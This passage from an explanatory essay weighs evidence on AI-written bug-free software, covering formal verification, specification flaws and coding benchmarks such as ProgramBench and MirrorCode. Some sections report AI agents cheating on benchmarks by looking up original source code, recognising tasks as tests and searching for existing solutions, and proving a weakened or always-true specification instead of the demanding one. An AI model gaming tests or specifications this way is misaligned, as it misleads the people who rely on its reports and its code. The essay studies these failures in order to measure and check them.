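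At the time, Csmith didn't generate programs with text strings, fractional numbers or functions that call themselves, so this result provides no evidence about how CompCert handles those. But the method tests verified and unverified code in the same way, which is rare in comparisons of software quality.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16. Each system stores copies of data on several computers and has to keep them consistent when messages are lost or machines crash.

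| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that a request always arrives in one piece, and crashed when it didn't |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report an incorrect program as verified |
| Specification | 2 | The specification didn't rule out carrying out the same request twice |

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols that keep the copies consistent, though they searched for them specifically. Mature systems without proofs have many bugs in that part. Most of the 16 bugs they did find were in a few hundred lines at the edge of the verified code, where programmers had written down, or assumed without saying so, how the network and disk behave. They then built a testing tool for those edges that could detect 13 of the 16.

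Defect densities for verified software should exclude proof from the line count, because proof never runs. Much of the three systems' 108,000 lines is proof. Dividing the 16 bugs by that total gives 0.15 per 1,000 lines, close to the Cleanroom figure, but the density per line of working code must be higher.

### What seL4 proved and what it cost

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel controls which programs may use the processor and memory, so a fault in it can compromise everything else on the machine. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a machine-checked proof that seL4's 8,700 lines of C match an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of lower-level code were correct.

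The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on work specific to seL4 and the rest on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Testing and early use had already found 16 faults in the C code, and the proof work found another 144. Together these make about 18 faults per 1,000 lines, which is within the range that McConnell gives for Microsoft's in-house testing, so the programmers weren't unusually careful.

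Klein's team showed that people can prove the correctness of a program nearly as long as Marcus's prediction specifies. But the proof took 20 person-years, or about a thousand person-weeks, and the bet between Marcus and Brundage allows only 10 person-weeks per task. At seL4's rate, verifying the 12,000 lines of the tool-hire program would take about 28 person-years. The tool-hire program is simpler than a kernel, but the correct behaviour of its screens, invoices and payments is harder to express in logic.

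### The dispute over program proof

Computer scientists and philosophers were arguing about the value of such proofs decades before AI could write them. In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people read its proof, explain it to each other and build on it. They said proofs about programs would never earn that trust because they are too long and tedious for anyone to read.

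Proof checkers answer much of this objection, since a computer can go through every step of a proof however dull it is. But people then have to trust the checker. Anthropic has announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how a bug in Lean, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, made a very short false proof of the same theorem appear checked. The bug doesn't show that Anthropic's proof is wrong, but it does mean that Lean's acceptance of a proof was weaker evidence than it seemed.

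Checking a proof with several programs written by different people helps protect against a bug in any one of them. Lean is designed so that only a small core, the *kernel*, has to be right for its proofs to be sound. According to Lean (2026), there are now several independent kernels, and anyone can build and submit another. These kernels provide some of the scrutiny that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought program proofs would lack. The specification needs human scrutiny more than the proof does, and it is often short enough for people to read.

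Brian Cantwell Smith raised a different objection in 1985. A program works with a simplified model of the world, and a proof relates the program to that model but doesn't show that the model matches the world. His example was an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a Soviet missile attack in 1960 when its radar had picked up the rising moon. The Wi-Fi handshake and Bentley's binary search fit his argument well.

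James Fetzer went further in 1988. He argued that only an abstract algorithm can be proved correct, because a running program is a physical process, and we can learn what a physical process will do only by observing it. Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989) replied angrily in a letter to the journal that had published him. They accused Fetzer of misunderstanding the aim of verification and recommended introductory reading. Gerhart, who had helped find the errors in Naur's program, was one of the signers.

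Fetzer was right that no proof can guarantee what a machine will do, because the proof is about a model of the machine. An engineer's calculation that a bridge will hold is also about a model, and people still want the calculation. The practical question is how often verified code fails in use, and the results for CompCert suggest that a proof about a model can predict a real program's behaviour very well.

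It is less clear how much practical difference proofs make. Tony Hoare developed much of the theory, but in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) he attributes software's reliability to design reviews, targeted testing, years of repairs and deliberate over-engineering, and concedes that proof had only a small direct role in large programs. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports that there is still considerable disagreement about whether verification is practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects.

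### How well AI writes verified code

AI might remove the main obstacle, which has been the human labour. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine AI models thousands of formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it meets them. The models usually had five attempts at each task and could see the checker's error messages. The share of tasks solved by at least one model was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

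Most of these tasks have solutions under 100 lines long, and the success rate fell as solutions got longer. Bursuc and colleagues think Verus is harder than Dafny partly because its proofs must account for the limit on how large a number the machine can store, the detail Bentley's proof left out.

They also tested the models on tasks from *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of 189 programming problems in Lean. *VERINA* argues that the main difficulties of writing verified code are largely the same in Lean, Dafny and Verus. But at least one model solved 87% of the VERINA tasks in Dafny and only 25% in Lean, so a claim that AI can write verified code needs to name the language.

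In those tests, the models received the formal specification. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task with 161 problems. The AI reads an English description, writes its own specification, and proves it equivalent to a hidden one that a person wrote. It then writes the code and proves that correct too. In CLEVER's original tests, no method completed more than one problem.

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on programs with several connected parts rather than single functions. They adapted 43 existing projects, including blockchain and distributed systems, and wrote or translated 2,705 specifications for them. An agent has to write all the missing code for a project and prove that it meets every specification.

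| Benchmark | Date | Best single system |
|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, Dafny | September 2025 | 68% |
| Vericoding, Verus | September 2025 | 31% |
| Vericoding, Lean | September 2025 | 18% |
| VERINA's tasks, Lean | September 2025 | 15% |
| CLEVER, from description to proof | May 2025 | 0.6% |
| CLEVER, from description to proof | May 2026 | 37% |
| Vero, whole projects | August 2026 | 63% |

The best system on Vero completed 27 of the 43 projects but couldn't prove any specifications on the hardest ones. There were ten projects that no system completed. The agents tended to prove specifications one at a time, but the hard projects needed a shared collection of intermediate results. On those projects, the agents also rewrote code in ways that broke proofs elsewhere. On easier ones, the freedom to choose the code helped, because an agent could replace a complicated algorithm with a simpler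 one that met the same specification.

That freedom is useful only if the specification contains everything that matters. One of Vero's examples is a small banking program with a rule that a new account has a balance of zero. A function that creates the account and deletes every other account satisfies that rule. Ye and colleagues therefore made sure that several specifications constrain each function.

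### Faulty specifications in the benchmarks

The benchmarks themselves show how hard it is to write specifications. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In these cases, the models' proofs were valid but proved something other than what the original problem required.

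CLEVER had a much higher rate, though its creators had taken care to exclude specifications that allow trivial solutions. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three coding agents on all 161 problems and asked them to report, with reasons, any that seemed impossible. The agents' reports uncovered 80 hidden specifications that were arguably wrong because they contradicted the English description or its examples. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all 80 findings. Earlier automatic testing had flagged only 18 problems.

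These faults account for most of the difference between the agents' low official score and their actual ability. An agent that understands the description correctly fails because it can't prove its specification equivalent to a wrong one. The best agent completed 59 of the 161 problems by CLEVER's own rules, but on problems without such faults it succeeded up to 96% of the time. The 96% is less certain than the 59 because it depends partly on the agents' own judgement of which specifications were valid.

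CLEVER's method could also accept worthless answers. If a hidden specification contradicts itself, for instance by requiring a number to be both above and below 10, no program can satisfy it, and it is logically equivalent to any other specification that no program can satisfy. An agent could therefore write an unrelated self-contradictory specification and prove the two equivalent, and the checker would accept the proof.

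### Larger verified programs

In early 2026, ten AI agents produced lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. According to Lean, they wrote the code and the proofs without human help, and the result passed zlib's test suite. The main theorem was that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

This is a strong guarantee against losing data, but on its own it has the same kind of gap as the sorting example, because a pair of functions that leave the data unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. Other theorems about lean-zip's parts, and the tests, have to show that lean-zip compresses data in the standard format.

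*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. Its author removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent look for bugs. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times on damaged and random files and found no memory errors in the verified code. Such errors caused many of zlib's past security holes. Lean prevents most of them even in programs without proofs, so the result is partly due to the language.

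The agent did find two faults elsewhere. The part that opens ZIP archives had no proofs, and a 156-byte file could crash it if the file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes. The other fault was in Lean's *runtime*, the code that supports every Lean program as it runs. When a program requests memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own use. If the requested size is close to the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum overflows, as it did in Bentley's binary search, and wraps round to a small number. The runtime then sets aside about 23 bytes and can write far more data than they can hold. Every version of Lean up to then had this fault.

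AI agents have also written proofs for existing code. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) covers 22 functions of another compression library, written in C. The proofs establish that the functions use memory safely and that any result they return is correct, provided their inputs meet the preconditions and the other functions they call behave as assumed. The agents' work on one function, lzma_decode, took 1,595 sessions. The agents also found a case where the original code did something the C language leaves undefined. People controlled the specifications throughout.

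Compression is unusually well suited to verification because it has a published standard, decades of tests and a main requirement that fits in one line of logic. The tool-hire program has none of these, so success with lean-zip is only weak evidence that AI could verify a program built from a shop manager's description.

### Why the specification needs an independent check

A proof checker can detect a disagreement between the code and the specification, but not a mistake that appears in both. This matters most when one AI system writes both, because it can build the same false assumption into each, such as that every day has 24 hours.

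Suppose the system misunderstands a requirement 10% of the time. If it writes both the specification and the code from the same understanding, the proof catches none of those mistakes. If someone else writes the specification and also misunderstands the requirement 10% of the time, independently, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases. When only one is wrong, the proof will normally fail and reveal the problem. In practice the benefit will be smaller, because some requirements are easy for everyone to misread, as Knight and Leveson found with their students.

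A system whose goal, from training or otherwise, is to get its proofs accepted can also weaken the specification, most simply by replacing a demanding postcondition with one that is always true. Bursuc and colleagues list this as one way a model could cheat, and prevented it by not letting models change the specification. That protection isn't available when the system must also write the specification, as it would for a shop manager who can't write logic.

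Having a person read the specification helps, but isn't enough. People wrote CLEVER's specifications, and half were arguably wrong. Ye's team reviewed every specification in Vero by hand and still missed several errors. They found those by letting agents prove instead that no program could satisfy a specification or that the project's original code violated it. The checker can verify such a proof, so nobody has to trust the agent. This works well for contradictory specifications but less well for weak ones, which are easy to satisfy and which correct code doesn't violate.

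A judge can look for weaknesses in a specification by writing deliberately bad programs and checking whether they satisfy it. For the tool-hire shop, one program could refuse all bookings and another could delete old bookings to make room for new ones. If either satisfies the specification, the specification is missing a requirement. Tests with known answers are another independent check, as the FrodoKEM case shows, provided that the system didn't write those answers too.

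Small error rates also add up in a large program. If 9% of specifications are too weak, as in Bursuc's sample, the chance that a program with 20 separately specified functions has no weak specifications is 0.91^20, or about 15%. That sample came from benchmark problems, many of them translated automatically, so the rate could be quite different for specifications that people check carefully. But a 10,000-line program may have hundreds of functions, and the error rate would have to be about one in 2,000 for even 100 specifications to have a 95% chance of all being strong enough.

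A judge who accepts proof as evidence that the tool-hire program is "bug-free" should therefore state what the proof covers. The judge might claim, for example, that the program never accepts overlapping bookings and always accepts a booking for a free tool, assuming that the database stores what it receives and that the staff's clock is right. Claims about the misaligned invoice column and the October overcharge would need separate evidence.

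## Testing whole programs written by AI

Proofs of whole programs are still rare, so most of the evidence about large AI-written programs comes from *test suites*, sets of tests that run automatically. A suite can pass faulty code and fail correct code, so anyone judging a program should examine the suite before relying on its results. The choice of suite can also change the result greatly. In 2026, the same AI model fully rebuilt none of the programs in one benchmark but solved 56% of the tasks in another that looks very similar.

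### Tests that are too weak or too strict

An AI system looks better than it is when tests are too weak to catch wrong code, and worse than it is when tests are so strict that they fail correct code.

Both kinds of bad test appear in well-known benchmarks. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove them from SWE-bench by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. It kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark METR used for its comparison with maintainers. Many bad tests remained, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

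For the new audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too strict. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description didn't mention, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three. The other seven had miscellaneous flaws.

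The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. That choice also made weak tests hard to find, since models tend to pass problems with weak tests. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the 500, and if they were all impossible, no system could score above 83.6%. Yet Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) put Claude Opus 5 at 97% on 1 September, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have guessed some of the missing details or reproduced them from its training data.

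OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Leading models' scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. AI agents investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the 731. A separate review by engineers, five to each suspect task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

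The two reviews disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers reported in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Both reviews relied on the filter, so neither could catch a bad test in the 445 tasks that the filter let through. The leading model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. At least 56 of those must be tasks that the agents' review called broken, even if the model solved every sound task. The model may have passed some of those 56 with incorrect code because their tests were weak.

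Before any AI system starts work, a judge can check whether the test suite rejects correct programs or misses faults. Several correct programs by different people should all pass, and if one fails, a test is probably too strict. Copies of those programs with planted faults should all fail.

### Line coverage and hidden tests

The usual measure of a test suite's thoroughness is *line coverage*, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. Low coverage is a bad sign because many lines are untested. High coverage doesn't guarantee that the program is correct, because a line can work in the tests and fail in other cases. For example, the tool-hire program's pricing code has a line that treats each day as 24 hours, which is wrong only on the night the clocks change. A test that prices a weekend hire in April can run every line of that code, and the program will pass.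 Coverage also doesn't measure whether the tests check the program's answers.

Hidden tests stop an AI system from tailoring its code to the expected answers, but they don't help if a solution was in the system's training data. Benchmarks built from public code have this weakness because companies train their models on such code. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about SWE-bench problems. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description word for word. In another case, GPT-5.2 recalled a setting from the release notes for a later version of the web framework Django while working on a Django bug. The hidden tests required that setting, though the problem description didn't explicitly ask for it.

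A system may also look up the answer during a test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this *solution contamination* and gives the example of an agent that finds a later fix for the fault in the project's history. A programmer facing a new fault has no later fix to look up, so this kind of success doesn't show how the agent would do at real work.

Blocking internet access removes the easiest way to cheat, but according to Snorkel AI (2026), the ProgramBench team reported that agents gamed the benchmark even without it. Snorkel also looked for signs that a model recognised its task as a test. On 50 tasks, it found them in 49% of Claude Fable 5's runs and 16.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's. These signs tended to appear alongside a search for an existing solution.

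### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark used in the SpecFirst experiment, is the largest of the whole-program tests described here. Agents must recreate each of 200 open-source programs, in any language, from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. The original programs range from 212 to 2.7 million lines, with a median of 8,635. The median number of hidden tests per program is 770. According to Chen and colleagues, the benchmark labels 28 of the programs easy, 143 medium and 29 hard.

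Yang and colleagues used an AI agent to write a quarter of a million tests, too many to write by hand. The agent read each program's source code, ran the program on many inputs and recorded the results as the right answers. It then kept adding tests to reach lines that had not yet run. In a sample of 100 programs, its tests covered 79.7% of lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. But for 12 programs whose developers maintain tests of the whole program's behaviour, the agent's tests covered 62% and the developers' covered 66%. For the video software FFmpeg, the figures were 47% and 59%.

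To find weak tests, Yang and colleagues ran the suites on a dummy program that was plainly wrong. The dummy passed 18.5% of tests on average when the agent wrote them without extra checks, and 3.7% when another tool flagged weak ones for revision. The researchers then removed every test the dummy could pass.

Strict tests should be rarer here than in SWE-bench, because the agent can run the original program and see exactly what output a test requires. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 suites and found no test that used a command or option missing from the documentation. A critic disputes this, reporting that the suite for seqtk, a biology program, tests two commands missing from the agent's documentation, so an agent could fail those tests because it never learned that the commands exist.

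At launch in May 2026, none of the nine models passed every test on any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on six of the 200 programs (3%). A typical program, with 770 tests, could fail 38 of them and still meet that threshold.

Those 38 failures might come from one fault or from 38. Yang and colleagues warn that partial scores are useful only for comparing models, because a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. They add that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably match the share of the program that works. If the tool-hire program had 500 tests for invoice layout and one for double bookings, it could fail only the last and score 99.8%, even though two customers could book the same ladder for the same day.

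A perfect score has limits too. The agent wrote the 770 tests to reach as much of the code as possible, so they aren't a random sample of real use. Even if they were, passing them all would show with 95% confidence only that the program fails less than once in about 260 uses. The tests also don't measure speed or memory, so a copy a thousand times slower than the original could pass.

The first full success came six days after the paper. On 12 May, Lieret (2026), one of ProgramBench's creators, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved a task at two effort settings, choosing C at one and Python at the other.

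Later scores are hard to interpret. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) appears to give that model a score of 7% on ProgramBench, third among 66 models, which would be 14 of 200 programs. Some lists of benchmark results show about 2% of tasks solved and also a figure of 87.6%. The 2% is probably the share of programs that passed every test, and the 87.6% the average share of tests passed. A program that passed 87.6% of 770 tests would still fail about 95.

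Anthropic's safeguards passed some requests for Claude Fable 5 to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows that this happened on every ProgramBench task in early independent tests, so a score recorded for Fable 5 in those tests may belong to Opus 4.8.

ProgramBench also provides less evidence about 10,000-line programs than its median suggests. More than half of the original programs are shorter than 10,000 lines, and the AI versions are shorter still. In the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median AI program had 1,173 lines and the median original had 3,068. A shorter program can be just as good, but success at that size doesn't test a prediction about 10,000-line programs.

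### MirrorCode

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published a similar benchmark with METR called *MirrorCode*. It asks an AI agent to recreate 25 programs, including bioinformatics tools, interpreters and compression software. The agent works from documentation and a runnable copy of the original, as in ProgramBench. Its version must reproduce the original's output exactly, including error messages, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes.

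The agent can see about two thirds of the tests and score its program on them any number of times. The rest, 34% on average, stay hidden. Epoch AI moves the finished code to a separate machine that doesn't contain the original program, so the agent's version can't pass by calling it. Epoch also told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded with the current setup. The agents have no internet access, so they can't download libraries, which brings the benchmark close to Marcus's rule against gluing libraries together.

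At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs, but none rebuilt any of the largest. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Most unsuccessful attempts still passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch thinks the leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

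These scores are older than Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so they probably understate what AI can do now. They also can't be compared with the scores on Epoch's regularly updated leaderboard, which drops the small programs and uses 15 medium and large ones, each in two programming languages, one common (usually Go) and one less common (Ada). Each model gets three attempts per task, with up to seven days and 10 billion *tokens* (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt.

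Epoch's favourite example is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. That range is so wide that it is better read as "weeks rather than hours".

The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The failed test involved an unusual input to a rarely used command for changing date annotations. Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote that this is strictly a failure under its own rule, but considers the result "near-perfect".

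Both descriptions are fair under different readings of "bug-free". One known fault in a program of about 16,000 lines would be 0.06 faults per 1,000 lines, lower than the 0.1 reported for Cleanroom teams. But the Cleanroom figure counts faults found after release, while the gotree figure counts faults found by one set of tests, many of which the agent could see while it worked. Years of use by biologists might well turn up more.

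### Why the two benchmarks disagree

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
| Tests the agent can see | None | About two thirds |
| Agent can check its score | No | Yes, on the visible tests |
| Limits on each attempt | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | 1 billion tokens, except on the largest programs, and no time limit |
| Solved by Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 56% |

Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench program, compared with $251 on gotree. But Yang and colleagues report that ProgramBench agents submitted their programs voluntarily, rather than being stopped by a limit, in 98.1% of 1,800 runs. GPT-5.4 spent an average of 33 cents per program, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it.

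The visible tests probably explain much of this. A MirrorCode agent that has finished its first version can run the scoring tool, see that 300 tests fail, and keep going. A ProgramBench agent sees no failures unless it thinks of an input to try on both programs. The visible tests also show which features matter, including some that a reader of the documentation might miss.

A bigger budget becomes useful once an agent knows what is wrong. *Links for 2026-04-12* (axisofordinary, 2026) quotes Epoch's early finding that models were still improving on the harder MirrorCode programs when they reached their token limits. Epoch thought Opus 4.6 could plausibly have rebuilt Pkl, a programming language, with more tokens. Later results make that look less certain, since no model solved any of the largest tasks even though one attempt ran for 19 days.

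The choice of programs also matters. ProgramBench includes FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter, which are far beyond anything the models could rebuild. But no model fully solved its small utilities at launch either, so the large programs don't explain its score of zero. Quality control is a likelier explanation. Epoch had only 25 programs, so it could check by hand that each task was fair, which would have taken far more work for 200.

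Some critics think ProgramBench is close to impossible because a user manual is much less detailed than a specification, and nobody could discover every format that FFmpeg handles by running it for six hours. In *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1*, nickcheng0921 (2026) objects that programmers rarely have a finished copy of the program they are supposed to write, except when reverse-engineering one, and doubts the quality of the machine-made tests. Yang and colleagues compare running the original program to asking a product manager what the program should do in a given case.

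That comparison is reasonable for one question at a time, but it leaves out the difficulty of knowing which questions to ask. ProgramBench is harder than ordinary work in this respect, because the agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, which the agent being tested can't see. It is easier in another respect, because the agent can query the original program repeatedly and always get a correct answer, whereas a tool-hire manager may be mistaken or lose patience.

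A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) argued that MirrorCode is too easy because its programs are mostly collections of standard functions that an AI can write one at a time. Gotree gives this some support, since its 16,000 lines are divided among 40 commands, an average of 400 lines each. A system that writes 40 fairly separate small programs hasn't shown that it can write one large program whose parts all depend on each other. But MirrorCode also includes interpreters, which are harder to divide in this way, and Epoch believes that MirrorCode's hardest programs would take a person months.

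Memorization is a concern for both benchmarks, since all but a few of MirrorCode's programs and all of ProgramBench's are public. Press (2026), another of ProgramBench's creators, replied that scores near 0% at launch show that models don't memorize the answers. Such low scores rule out perfect recall of whole programs, but partial recall could still raise the share of tests a model passes from 60% to 80%. Yang and colleagues also made models write in a different language from the original, which should make copying from memory harder. The two Claude Opus models did noticeably worse, while all three GPT models did better. Epoch screened its programs for signs of memorization and found that models solved several programs with no such signs and failed some that had them. It concludes that memorization didn't dominate the results but may have contributed.

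Cheating is a much bigger risk when models have internet access. Yang and colleagues gave four models unrestricted access and told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges decided that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cheated on 36% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20% and GPT-5 mini on 1%, mostly by looking up the original source code. The judges disagreed with each other on 40% to 57% of tasks for the first three models, so evaluators who can't prevent cheating shouldn't count on detecting it afterwards.

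Neither result measures how well people would do. An engineer who tried some MirrorCode programs as a human comparison couldn't recall ever passing every test. Most programs have faults, and an exact copy has to reproduce them, including ones a good programmer would rather fix. Failing to match the output exactly is therefore weak evidence that an AI system is worse than a person.

### A 100,000-line C compiler

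In February 2026, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, described an AI-written program ten times as long as Marcus's prediction requires. Carlini set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a compiler for the language C. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. They had no internet access and used no outside code except Rust's standard library.

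The compiler can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for three processor families, and large programs such as FFmpeg and the database PostgreSQL. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites that Carlini tried, including one that the GCC compiler's developers use to find faults.

The remaining 1% matters more for a compiler than for most programs, because a compiler's mistakes can cause bugs in the programs it compiles. At that rate, it would fail to translate ten out of 1,000 small test programs correctly. Building Linux is strong additional evidence that the compiler works, since a kernel is large and small errors can stop it from running, but starting a machine uses only part of the kernel's code.

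Carlini lists the compiler's limitations. To start Linux on ordinary PCs, the compiler had to produce a short piece of code in an old 16-bit format that fits in 32 kilobytes. Its version took more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker, two supporting tools, were still faulty, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. The compiler can't build some projects, and its code with every optimization turned on is less efficient than GCC's with every optimization turned off.

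Near the end of the project, the agents also often broke old features when they added new ones. Carlini introduced stricter automatic checks on every change, but new features and repairs still frequently broke other parts of the compiler. He tried hard to remove several of its limitations but didn't fully succeed, and he concluded that the program had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

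Newer models still have difficulty building on their own work. Snorkel AI publishes results for a benchmark in which agents extend programs step by step, with 196 steps across 36 problems. The top three entries, which use GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed the core tests on 69% to 74% of steps but met the benchmark's strict measure on 14% to 16%.

No human wrote the compiler's code, but Carlini put most of his effort into tests and feedback. He found high-quality test suites, wrote scripts to build other people's software with the new compiler, and watched for mistakes so that he could write tests for them. He thought the agents needed a nearly perfect check on their work, because otherwise they would solve the wrong problem.

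Carlini's most important contribution was a way to use GCC as a test oracle. When the 16 agents first tried to build Linux, they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately, and overwrote each other's work. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the kernel failed, the bug involved the files the new compiler had compiled, and the agents could narrow it down by having GCC compile more of them. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

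This method needs an existing, working C compiler and someone who knows how to test another compiler against it. Marcus's "non-expert user" wouldn't know how. The project shows that AI can write a difficult 100,000-line program when it has an expert's tests and a finished program to compare with, but not that it could do the same from a shop manager's four pages, for which there is no finished program to compare with.

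Whether the new compiler is good by human standards depends on what it is compared with. GCC is clearly better, but many people have worked on it for decades, and even GCC mistranslated some of the random programs in the Csmith experiments. One engineer working for two weeks would be very unlikely to write a compiler that can build Linux. Carlini estimated that the $20,000 was a fraction of what it would cost him to write the program himself. Running Csmith on the new compiler would measure its faults more fairly than listing the projects it can build.

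### The port of Bun

A *port* is a rewrite of an existing program in another programming language. One large example is the July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from Zig to Rust. This port gives an AI system more help than any of the earlier cases, because the old source code shows both what the program should do and how to do it. Human programmers had already divided the program into parts and decided how those parts should work together.

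A port is therefore poor evidence of whether AI can write software from a description. It is better evidence of whether AI can make a very large number of changes without breaking things, which Carlini's agents struggled to do.

Faults that users report after a port need to be sorted into those the AI copied and those it introduced. If a script crashes in both the Rust version and the last Zig version, the AI copied the fault faithfully, and by the standard of the reference program there is no bug. If the script worked in the Zig version, the fault is new. The port may also have removed old faults, since Rust's compiler rejects many memory mistakes that Zig's accepts. A total of reported faults is little use unless copied and new faults are counted separately, and a judge would also need the number of faults reported in the Zig version over a similar period.

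A port that passes the project's whole existing suite may still have new faults, in behaviour that users rely on but nobody tested.

### The cases under three readings

The table shows how each case fares under three readings of Marcus's prediction. "No failure at all" is the literal reading, applied to the tests that have been run. "No worse than a competent human" requires a comparison with people doing the same work. "Good enough to use" means a buyer who knew about the remaining faults could still sensibly use the program. None of these programs was written from a non-expert user's description, so none directly tests the prediction.

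| Case | What people supplied | No failure at all | No worse than a competent human | Good enough to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench, best model at launch | Original program and documentation | No, on all 200 programs | Evidence missing: no human results | Evidence missing: partial scores don't show it |
| ProgramBench, first task solved by GPT-5.5 | Original program and documentation | Yes on the hidden tests, unknown beyond them | Evidence missing: no human results | Probably, if speed is acceptable |
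| MirrorCode, programs solved | Original program, documentation and most of the tests | Yes on every test, unknown beyond them | Probably, but only informal human attempts | Probably, if speed is acceptable |
| MirrorCode, gotree | Original program, documentation and most of the tests | No, 1 failure in 2,001 tests | Evidence missing: human time is an estimate and human faults are unmeasured | Probably, except for one rare command |
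| MirrorCode, largest programs at launch | Original program, documentation and most of the tests | No | Evidence missing: no full human attempts | Evidence missing: most failed attempts pass 90% of tests, which may not be enough |
| Carlini's C compiler | Test suites, automatic checks and GCC as an oracle | No, about 1% of tests fail | No against GCC, evidence missing for a small team | For some projects, but not as a general replacement for GCC |
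| Port of Bun | The complete Zig program | Evidence missing: new and inherited faults need separating | Evidence missing: needs fault counts for both versions | Evidence missing: needs failure rates in use |
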